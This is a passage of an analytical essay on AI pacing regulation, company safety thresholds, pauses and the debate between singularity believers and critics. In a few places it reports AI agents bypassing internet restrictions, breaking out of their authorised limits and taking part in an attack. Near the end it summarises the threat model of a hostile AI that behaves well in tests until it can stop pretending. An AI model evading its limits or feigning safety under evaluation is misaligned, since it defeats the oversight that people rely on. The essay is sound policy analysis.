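In November, Amodei turned his plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would require companies to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and host outside evaluators. It would also govern the overall pace of the most advanced AI and, as a separate principle, set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A speed limit on self-improvement is the clearest example of a rule aimed at an intelligence explosion. Ord also mentions monthly limits on capability gains, compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability, and bans on some methods of self-improvement.

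Earlier figures give an idea of what such a limit would cost. Doubling the effective computing power behind a model has gone with a gain of about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and effective computing power grows about 11-fold a year. Together, these imply a gain of nearly 16 points a year. Suppose that a law allowed one point a month. The permitted growth in effective computing power would be

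$$2^{12/4.5} \approx 6.3 \text{ times a year}$$

A chief executive who supported this limit would be proposing that their own company, like others, give up much of its planned growth. Nobody in the industry has named a number for such a limit.

Even this limit would be hard to apply, because capability rises in jumps. A new model may gain five points on the day it appears. Regulators would have to average over many months, during which a fast loop could complete several rounds. They would also need to know how long each round takes, which Ord wants companies to report. He is most interested in two kinds of round: the initial training of a model and the later training in which it practises on tasks with checkable answers. If a company's last four rounds took 8, 7, 5 and 3 months, regulators would have reason to look closely, even if its public benchmark scores had barely moved. The law would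 also have to define when a round begins and ends, because otherwise a company could make its rounds look longer by changing how it counts them.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for a longer list of figures, which would show how strong the loop from AI to better AI is:

| Figure | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train each model | Uncertain estimates for models since 2024 |
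| Staff, split by seniority and into researchers and engineers | Total headcount, which grew two- to threefold a year |
| Computing power for experiments, by field and over time | Rough estimates for a few companies |
| Computing power for running AI on research | Almost nothing |
| Yearly research spending, adjusted for prices | A few estimates from public filings, with no series over time |

The fourth row could matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort as an average of the growth in each input, weighted by its share of spending. Their threshold of 15 per cent per index point assumes that effort triples every year. Suppose instead that staff account for a third of spending and grow 2.5-fold, experiments account for half and grow 3.3-fold, and running AI accounts for a sixth and grows tenfold. Effort then grows by a factor of

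$$2.5^{1/3} \times 3.3^{1/2} \times 10^{1/6} \approx 3.6$$

and the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. A single unpublished share can therefore change whether the loop appears to sustain itself. Publishing these figures would slow nobody down directly, but it would reveal something about each company's strategy, so a company that volunteered them would be giving better evidence of concern than another open letter.

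### Thresholds that companies set themselves

AI companies have written safety policies for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the conditions these policies set for halting development if safeguards are inadequate. Some of the conditions concern AI that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI defined two levels of self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produces each generation of improvement in a fifth of the time one took in 2024. OpenAI's example of a generation was the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at that speed. In August 2026, Axios reported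 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

An outsider could hardly tell when a model had reached "High", because the comparison is with researchers in 2024 and OpenAI can't have its staff work that way again. The time limit in "Critical" is also hard to check from outside, though it looks easier, because OpenAI decides what counts as a generation and outsiders see only the models it releases. Because the speed must last several months, the threshold can also be confirmed only late. Three months at five times the old pace would bring 15 months' worth of progress before anyone could be sure that the model had crossed the line.

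Anthropic's measure is a doubling of the pace. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company set a threshold at two years of average progress, by the standard of 2018 to 2024, within one year. It estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so the threshold was

$$35^2 \approx 1{,}200 \text{ times in one year}$$

which Anthropic rounded to a thousand. This is a real number, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. If effective computing power now grows 11-fold a year, a doubling of today's pace would mean $11^2 = 121$ times a year, far short of the threshold. The two estimates use different methods, so the comparison is rough. It still shows how a company could truthfully report that progress had doubled and that it had not crossed its own line.

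METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up, and its range still included values below and above a doubling. This is a strong argument for embedded evaluators, because if only the company can check whether it has crossed a threshold, everyone else has to trust it to say so.

### Laws that mostly leave the pace alone

European law treats self-improvement as a risk to assess. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a possible systemic risk once its training has taken more than $10^{25}$ operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, or face fines. The Act's introductory notes mention models that train other models, and the accompanying 2025 code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider. The trigger is observable,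 at least to the developer, but it is based on the size of the training run rather than on self-improvement. The Act doesn't limit how much a company may use AI to speed up its research, provided the company manages the risks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents, regardless of how much AI accelerates AI research. The lead sponsors of three state AI laws evidently didn't expect their statutes to control the pace of AI development. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately, because such coordinated efforts were "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe.

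President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could ask how much research AI does, but none of these measures limits the amount, and a company that ignored the accord would face no legal penalty. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is better evidence that the companies accept some oversight than that they expect an intelligence explosion.

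### Pauses and a dropped pledge

A company's actions are harder to fake than its signature. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. The Associated Press reported that in September, after an agent bypassed restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

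Expensive acts are better evidence that a company fears its models, because fewer companies would perform them for other reasons. Suppose that 60 per cent of companies that feared their models would pause for two weeks after an incident, and so would 40 per cent of companies that feared only lawsuits and lost customers. The pause then multiplies the odds that a company fears its models by 1.5, which raises an observer's estimate from 50 per cent to 60. Now suppose that 30 per cent of the first group would stop for six months, but only 3 per cent of the second. A six-month stop multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the same observer's estimate from 50 per cent to 91.

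Government action forced some of this year's delays, so those delays aren't evidence of what the companies believe. Fortune's July report notes that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' findings. The voluntary pauses followed incidents in which agents broke out of their limits. This suggests that the companies feared losing control of the systems they already had, a risk that doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

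However, Fortune (2026) reported in September that both companies were said to be working on more powerful models while they investigated the incidents. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor and the newsletter Transformer, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The original pledge did well on this test because it set a condition for pausing and required a sacrifice, but Anthropic dropped it before anyone could see the company make that sacrifice. Amodei now writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so the new promise depends on what the company itself believes.

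Anthropic argues in its defence that stopping alone would achieve little. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view in the industry that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. In the table, higher numbers are better for the company making the choice.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
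| Company races | 4 | 2 |

A company scores one point more by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does. But if both race, each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get by slowing down together. A chief executive can therefore call for a slowdown and keep racing without contradiction. But an executive in this position should welcome an enforceable rule that also binds their own company, and should say how strict it ought to be. Amodei has welcomed such a rule but has not yet said how strict it should be.

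### Publicity and protection from rivals

Many people suspect a simpler motive, since a warning that a product may be too powerful for civilisation also advertises its power. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January 2026 essay about AI risks "also reads as a positioning statement". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his September plan and mentions that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It is no longer obvious that there is "no profit in publicizing the dangers", as Joy wrote in 2000.

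The more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to shut out competitors. If hosting evaluators and writing reports costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10 per cent for one that earns $100 million. Rules can therefore protect large companies even when they apply to every company.

Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the charge and thinks Amodei feels obliged to describe what he expects to happen. Since readers can't inspect his motives, they can test the charge by checking whom his proposed rules would burden. Embedded evaluators would go only to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and would report its incidents. Requiring them would therefore be a poor way to crush small rivals or win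 good publicity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for a law.

Other parts of Anthropic's programme fit the charge better. Willison notes that the company called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the output of another developer's model. A crackdown may be good for safety, but it also protects Anthropic's investment. In the same statement, the company said it had never advocated a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run.

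Other critics take the danger more seriously than Amodei does. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself, and that its safety standards are "still woefully inadequate". Dismissing the warnings as a sales pitch would mean dismissing these critics too, although they have no AI model to sell. A suspicious motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

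### Rules that don't need an explosion

Much of this dispute would matter less if governments could make good rules without settling it. Noah Smith argued in November, in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that safety policy need not depend on an intelligence explosion. The attack on Hugging Face supports him. The agents involved came from ordinary development, so even a government that thought self-improvement was a fantasy would have reason to require better security and prompt reports of such incidents. Amodei bases his case for slowing down on both recursive self-improvement and that attack, and the second reason would remain if the first were wrong.

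Testing, auditing, incident reports and embedded evaluators are useful whether AI progress explodes, continues steadily or stalls. A speed limit on self-improvement or a duty to report generation times makes much less sense if an explosion is impossible, so support for those rules is better evidence of what a person expects.

The possibility that AI progress will accelerate still matters for when to pass laws. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law and AI progresses at a steady pace, the law arrives two years' progress late. If the pace doubles after the first year, the law arrives three years' progress late, measured at the original rate, and the systems it describes may no longer be in use. Legislators who are unsure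 whether progress will accelerate could pass the generally useful rules now and specify in advance what measured acceleration would bring the stricter ones into force.

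## How believers and critics describe each other

People who suspect AI executives of exaggerating danger to sell their products are explaining why the executives hold a view, not testing whether it is right. Both sides have argued this way for decades. Critics describe believers as worshippers, fantasists or salesmen, and believers describe critics as blind, frightened or unwilling to admit defeat. Most of these descriptions are at best evidence about the people, though a few are evidence about the singularity.

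### What "singularitarian" means

The Extropian Mark Plus defined a "singularitarian" in 1991 as someone who believes the concept of a singularity. Others later used the word for activists who want to help bring one about. Yudkowsky's stricter definition in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) required a singularitarian to regard the singularity as possible, free of anything mystical and good for the world, and to work towards it. Kurzweil's 2005 definition was looser, covering anyone who "understands the Singularity" and has reflected on what it means for their own life. That wording takes the event for granted and makes a critic look like someone who hasn't understood it.

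Yudkowsky is still a singularitarian by the 1991 definition, but not by his own. When he co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, he wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Within eight months he had begun to worry that it might not be benevolent, and he now campaigns to stop companies from building it.

Critics often ignore these differences. The subtitle of Salvo's *A Singular Techno-Savior* describes singularitarians as awaiting "the Advent of Their Blessed Hope", which doesn't fit those who expect AI to kill them. A critic can also reject the word but accept the forecast. In *The Singularity is Nonsense*, Tim Tyler expects machine intelligence to keep growing rapidly, but thinks that talk of a "singularity" makes futurists look incompetent, because no point on an exponential curve is singular.

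### Rapture, fiction, marketing and ideology

The best-known insult is "the rapture for nerds", which the science journalist John Horgan credits to the novelist Ken MacLeod. It likens programmers' hopes for a computer to some Christians' belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven in the end times. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum introduced its 2008 issue on the singularity with *Waiting for the Rapture*. In that issue, Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and attributed its appeal to a yearning for transcendence. That description fits people who hope to live forever as software much better than it fits an economist who estimates the returns to AI research.

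Scholars of religion have made the comparison more carefully. Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, argues that such beliefs result from Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world, and notes that other approaches are common in Japan. Geraci and Robinson connect the structure of Kurzweil's and Moravec's claims to texts such as the Book of Revelation. Singler describes openly atheist communities that still return to religious stories. These accounts could all be true even if an intelligence explosion were about to begin. They may explain why some forecasts attract an audience, but nobody can use them to estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find.

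Critics also accuse believers of mistaking science fiction for a forecast. Cory Doctorow, who has written stories about intelligent machines, says on the Lifeboat Foundation's website that such stories have "the same relation to futurism as romance novels do to love". Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, written in 2014, notes that storytellers tend to skip over how an intelligent machine comes about. The AI in Vinge's novella *True Names* grows from a scrap of code left over from a government project, and Skynet in *The Terminator* "got smart". The article argues that believers skip the same step when they assume that enough processing power will produce intelligence. This is a fair complaint about any claim without a mechanism, but it is less fair to Good or to the growth equations, which describe how one improvement would lead to the next.

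The same article quotes Naam, who said engineers were "just building better and better specialized systems". That described Deep Blue well, but a single language model can now write poems, programs and mathematical proofs. His doubt that software could improve itself without limit is still reasonable.

Logan and Braga (2020), in *AI and the Singularity*, complain that wishful thinking, marketing and imagination have replaced "trustworthy data and grounded research". But they hold their own claim to no higher standard, concluding that AI by itself "will never entirely replace human intelligence" largely from one episode in astronomy. Automatic software missed part of the signal from two merging neutron stars because of a glitch at one detector, and a scientist, Reed Essick, found it by checking the records himself. This is a good reason to check such software, but a single failure can't establish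 a permanent limit on AI.

The newest charge is ideological. In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres introduced scholars to the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements overlap, have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the race to build AGI at the expense of people AI already harms. If they are right, the public has good reason to ask who sets the goals of AI research, but a movement's history doesn't show whether AI will speed up that research. The label also covers people with opposite aims, such as Kurzweil, who looks forward to superintelligence, and Yudkowsky, who wants to prevent it.

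### Belief without evidence

The strongest academic form of the religious charge comes from Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, an abstract that they expanded into a book chapter with Paul Bello in 2012. Fideism is the view that faith doesn't need the support of reason. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The claim that the singularity will come within about a century is "weighty and unseen". It would matter enormously, and nobody has observed it. The 2012 version adds that the event lies in the future.
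2. Belief in a claim of this kind can rest only on rational argument, direct perception or faith.
3. The rational arguments for the singularity fail.
4. Nobody has perceived it, and what we do perceive counts against it, because a sharp toddler uses language far better than any machine.
5. So people who believe in it are fideists, and nobody should take fideists seriously in science and engineering.

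The conclusion is about believers, not the future. The 2012 chapter says explicitly that the singularity might still happen.

Step 2 is the weakest. The claim that a major earthquake will strike Istanbul this century is weighty, unseen and in the future. Seismologists infer it from fault movements and the dates of past earthquakes. They can't deduce it from axioms or perceive it, yet nobody calls them fideists. The Bringsjords allow weaker forms of each position. Moderate rationalism, for example, requires an "evident" argument instead of a proof. If a weak enough form accepts probable arguments, the seismologists pass. But then belief in the singularity might pass too, and critics have to weigh the arguments for it before they can call anyone a fideist.

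For step 3, the 2012 chapter attacks Chalmers's premise that people will build human-level AI. If human minds process information in ways that no ordinary computer can match, AI running on ordinary computers could never reach human level. This supposition involves no contradiction, so the premise isn't certain. Michael Anissimov, a singularity advocate, replied that there is no good evidence for such powers in the brain, and that people who believe in human exceptionalism look for arguments afterwards. The first part of his reply is good, but the second is speculation about motives. The chapter's argument requires only that such powers be possible, but it shows only that the premise is uncertain. An uncertain premise can still be well supported, and Chalmers never claimed to have proved this one.

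Step 4 has held up poorly. In the 2025 study of the Turing test, participants usually took GPT-4.5 for the human. Toddlers no longer have the advantage that the Bringsjords described, but they still have an important one, because they learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs. The 2012 chapter also proposed as a milestone a program that could write other programs from simple functions in mathematical notation. Vinge replied that this sounded feasible with the software of the day. Language models now routinely write much harder programs.

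Vinge's broader reply was that pure deduction isn't much use outside mathematics. People who plan for future technology usually have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He didn't mind if some of them also had a little faith, because entrepreneurs without faith would fail less often but invent less.

The word "fideist" is also a poor fit for most singularitarians on LessWrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fideism appears to hold that reason is unnecessary and inappropriate for justifying religious belief. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Charlie Stross: Federov’s Rapture* pointed out that most singularitarians there think they need evidence and have it. They would be mistaken if they overrated that evidence, but that wouldn't make them fideists. The label would fit someone who kept announcing the singularity whatever happened.

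### Living on as software

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot compares science and faith in the same 2012 volume, but she focuses mainly on the hope that people will survive death as computer programs. She finds close parallels with religion, including resurrection, a new kind of body and a godlike power that cares about us. She also draws on terror management theory, a psychological account of how people defend themselves against the fear of death, but says this doesn't falsify the singularity hypothesis any more than it falsifies religion.

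Her argument about personal identity doesn't depend on the parallels. Suppose a company scans Ann's brain and runs two copies of it. If Ann is identical to both copies, they must be identical to each other. But they are two different programs, which could go on to lead different lives, so having Ann's mental pattern isn't enough to be Ann. Defenders can answer, as the philosopher Derek Parfit did, that strict identity matters less than having a successor with one's memories and character.

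The systems theorist Francis Heylighen agreed with Proudfoot about the parallels and thought religion had directly inspired the software version. He dismissed her distinctions as "analytic nitpicking" without practical importance. But someone deciding whether to pay for a back-up would surely want to know whether they will wake up in it. The dispute matters much less for an intelligence explosion, which could happen even if nobody survived as software.

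### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

In October 2011, *Technology Review* published an exchange whose predictions can now be partly checked. In "The Singularity Isn't Near", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. AI Impacts summarizes their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. They argued that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and that getting the software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. They thought science would have to speed up massively to understand the brain by 2045. They expected a "complexity brake" instead, in which every discovery reveals how much more there is to explain.

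Critics also complained that AI was brittle. Medical programs contained detailed knowledge of the human body but couldn't work out that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. A reader in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* suspected that human-level AI would not be far off by the time a machine could make this inference.

Kurzweil replied a week later. To show that software improves too, he cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. That is a 43-million-fold improvement:

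$$1{,}000 \text{ (faster processors)} \times 43{,}000 \text{ (better algorithms)} = 43 \text{ million}$$

He argued that the brain's design can't be more complicated than the genome that specifies it. The genome has three billion base pairs of two bits each, or 750 million bytes. He estimated that this could be compressed to 50 million bytes, about half of which concerns the brain. But a genome works only inside a living cell and an environment, which the estimate leaves out, so 25 million bytes may badly understate what engineers would have to know.

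In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) also commented on Allen himself, writing that "it appears that he has not actually read the book". He attributed Allen's doubts to "scientist's pessimism", the tendency of specialists to see only the next obstacle.

| Point | Made by | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level software needs an understanding of the brain, a copy of one or an equivalent built from scratch | Allen and Greaves | Open, but AI has gone much further without brain science than they expected |
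| AI can't infer that a tightrope walker has good balance | Allen and Greaves | No longer true |
| Understanding gets harder as it gets deeper | Allen and Greaves | Supported in several fields, and open for research that AI does itself |
| Algorithms improve as well as hardware | Kurzweil | Confirmed for AI, though the rate is uncertain |
| The genome limits the complexity of the brain's design | Kurzweil | Not tested, because engineers took another route |
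| Allen hadn't read the book | Kurzweil | Irrelevant to all of the above |

Engineers took a route closest to the third, building from scratch. They trained neural networks on huge amounts of text without first working out how people think, and they still don't fully understand what happens inside the networks. The day after the article appeared, Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can model systems they don't understand. He was right about the principle but so far not about the method, since he had brain scans in mind. The tightrope example was a poor milestone, because language models make the inference easily and people still disagree about how close the models are to human level.

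Whether Allen had read the book could matter to someone who wanted to know if he had answered Kurzweil's best arguments, but that person could find out by comparing the two texts. Kurzweil argued in much the same way in a letter to Commentary, where he accused a reviewer, Kevin Shapiro, of lacking knowledge about AI. But he also made a point that readers could check. Shapiro had written that successful AI worked by trial and error, and Kurzweil objected that most useful problems have far too many possible solutions for that. His objection holds for blind guessing, but today's models do learn partly by trial and error when they practise on tasks with checkable answers, so Shapiro's description looks better now than it did then.

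### Denial, poor imagination and moving goalposts

Someone who says that critics are in denial can count both agreement and disagreement as support. Popular Science showed in 2014 how easily the charge can be reversed. Perhaps people ignored Vinge and Kurzweil because they couldn't face hard truths, or perhaps believers were in denial about decades of failed predictions. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon said in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected AGI within three to eight years. These failures are evidence about how well people forecast AI, and accusing either side of denial adds nothing to that evidence.

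Kurzweil often says that critics lack imagination because they expect change to be linear when it is exponential. Some critics have deserved this criticism. Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) claimed that it took "considerable delusion" to believe that even mildly human-like AI was approaching. Seven years later, people were mistaking GPT-4.5 for a person. But whether someone can imagine something isn't an argument for or against it. It is better to ask both sides for a number, because a critic who expects steady progress and a believer who expects doublings will make different predictions for next year.

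Believers also accuse critics of moving the goalposts. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, according to The New Atlantis, Kurzweil complained that people dismiss every advance once they understand how it works. The magazine's otherwise critical reporter called this a fair point. Vinge made the same complaint in his reply to the 2012 chapter. The charge is justified when a critic says that a machine will never do something, or that doing it would prove intelligence, and then denies that it matters once a machine does it. Selmer Bringsjord can't be accused of this over the Turing test, because he conceded in 1992 that machines would pass it one day.

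Critics are sometimes right to raise their standard for machine intelligence, when evidence shows the old one was too low. Many people once expected that a machine able to beat the world chess champion would also be able to discuss poetry. Deep Blue showed that chess required much less general intelligence than they had thought. A critic who raises the standard should admit that the old one was wrong and state the new one. Believers who postpone a date for the singularity should likewise admit that the earlier date was wrong. Kurzweil and Kapor avoided much of this trouble by writing down the rules of their bet in advance.

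In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, considered whether companies might promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies once promoted doubt about the harm from smoking. He thought most scepticism at the time was honest. But he expected such a campaign to work well if companies tried it, because the subject is uncertain and there are plenty of sceptics to quote.

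An AI company might benefit from hype with one audience and scepticism with another. It might tell investors that its models will soon transform the world, and tell legislators that fears of superintelligence are fantasy. Listeners could notice the conflict by comparing the two statements. If a company quotes an honest sceptic for selfish reasons, its motive doesn't make the sceptic's argument any better or worse.

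### Scepticism that answers the claims

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, begins by stating the believers' view in terms they could accept. They expect that within a few years, AI will automate most of the work of improving AI and greatly speed it up. This will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at virtually every cognitive task, which will transform the world very soon afterwards. Williams doubts this, but says it would be wrong to dismiss the believers as charlatans like Elizabeth Holmes, who sold a blood test that didn't work. AI companies have built a huge industry on technology that does work. That is a good answer to a charge of fraud but only modest support for the forecast, because a company with a working product can still make bad predictions.

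Williams also cites results that are harder to dismiss. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, while working with Claude. Williams says others have since independently verified the proof.

Williams favours a "responsible" scepticism, whose holders accept such results. They don't call current systems glorified autocomplete, predict that progress is about to stop or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. Like Thorstad, they want unusually strong evidence for the superintelligence view, because it predicts the largest and fastest transformation in history. But Williams knows of no argument that refutes the view outright. He thinks that the best objections show at most that believers are wrong about speed and scale, and that governments should take seriously the possibility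 that believers are right.

Williams may concede less than he seems to with the phrase "directionally correct". A steady exponential and an intelligence explosion point in the same direction but differ in speed. Someone could agree with every objection Williams finds persuasive and still think no explosion in Good's sense will occur. Even so, his essay is useful to both sides because it identifies what they disagree about, and measurements such as METR's can bear on that.

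### When facts about the speaker are evidence

Facts about a speaker matter most when the speaker asks people to take a claim on trust. Anthropic says that its engineers are several times as productive with AI, and outsiders can't check this, so the company's financial interest is a reason for caution. Readers don't have to take anything in Good's argument on his word, so it would be no better or worse if he had owned shares in a computer company. Attacking the person instead of an argument like his is an ad hominem fallacy.

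An interest weakens testimony but doesn't reverse it. Suppose that a chief executive would call a new model revolutionary with a probability of 95 per cent if it were, and 90 per cent if it weren't. An independent researcher would say so with probabilities of 60 and 20 per cent. A listener who starts at even odds should then believe the claim with a probability of

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 51\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.20} = 75\%$$

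after hearing the executive or the researcher respectively. The executive's statement is nearly worthless, but it isn't evidence that the model is bad. The same calculation applies to critics. Allen had founded an institute for brain research, and a writer with an audience of sceptics may lose subscribers by changing sides. These interests are usually smaller than those of an AI company, but they also count only where the critic asks to be believed.

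Past accuracy is better evidence, provided the forecaster was chosen before the results were known. Williams mentions Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for AI up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well, and this is a reason to take his later forecasts more seriously. But if a hundred people each guessed at random on ten yes-or-no questions, about five of them would get at least eight right, and the public would probably hear about those five. In the same limited way, superforecasters' low odds on the mathematics olympiad count against them, and Simon's and Minsky's failed predictions count against researchers who make confident promises about AGI.

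The part of the ideological charge that matters here is Williams's observation that many people in the rationalist and effective altruist communities have settled on similar views about AI. If ten of them reached a forecast by reading the same three essays, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who worked separately. The same applies to sceptics who all learned their doubts from the same department or newsletter.

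The origin of an idea is rarely evidence against it, and treating it as evidence is called the genetic fallacy. The novelist Charles Stross traced singularitarian thought back to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox librarian. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion replied by asking whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one. Origins can still remove a reason for belief. If you find that your watch has stopped, you should no longer trust the time it shows, even though it might be right. Similarly, someone who believes in the singularity only because a childhood religion made such stories feel natural should look for a better reason. Most arguments about AI research don't depend on that feeling.

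Believers in the same discussion broke the rule themselves. One called Selmer Bringsjord "a complete joke" because he had argued that P equals NP, meaning that computers could quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Most experts believe the opposite. His argument relied on soap films, which form short networks between pegs. Another commenter objected that on harder problems the films may settle into a network that isn't quite the shortest. This objection is a good reason to doubt the soap-film argument, and perhaps to read his other work more carefully, but it doesn't identify an error in the argument about fideism.

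People who judge by labels can also miss things. A reader in *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* first met the singularity in something like a list of pseudosciences and dismissed it after seeing Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs. Some critics acknowledge their own leanings. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Scott Aaronson shares Kurzweil's values but not his technological optimism, and grants that temperament influences both their views.

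A resemblance between singularity claims and religion is relevant when both use a pattern of reasoning that can go wrong. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters*, finds such a pattern in Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence. Sceptical theists hold that apparently pointless suffering isn't good evidence against God, because God may have reasons that we can't see. Bostrom warns that an AI's good behaviour in tests isn't good evidence of safety, because a clever and hostile system would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. If no behaviour could count as evidence of safety, testing would be pointless. Defenders can answer by naming evidence that a pretender couldn't easily fake, such as measurements of what happens inside the model. Both sides can then work on the question of what counts as evidence of safety, whatever their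 views on religion.
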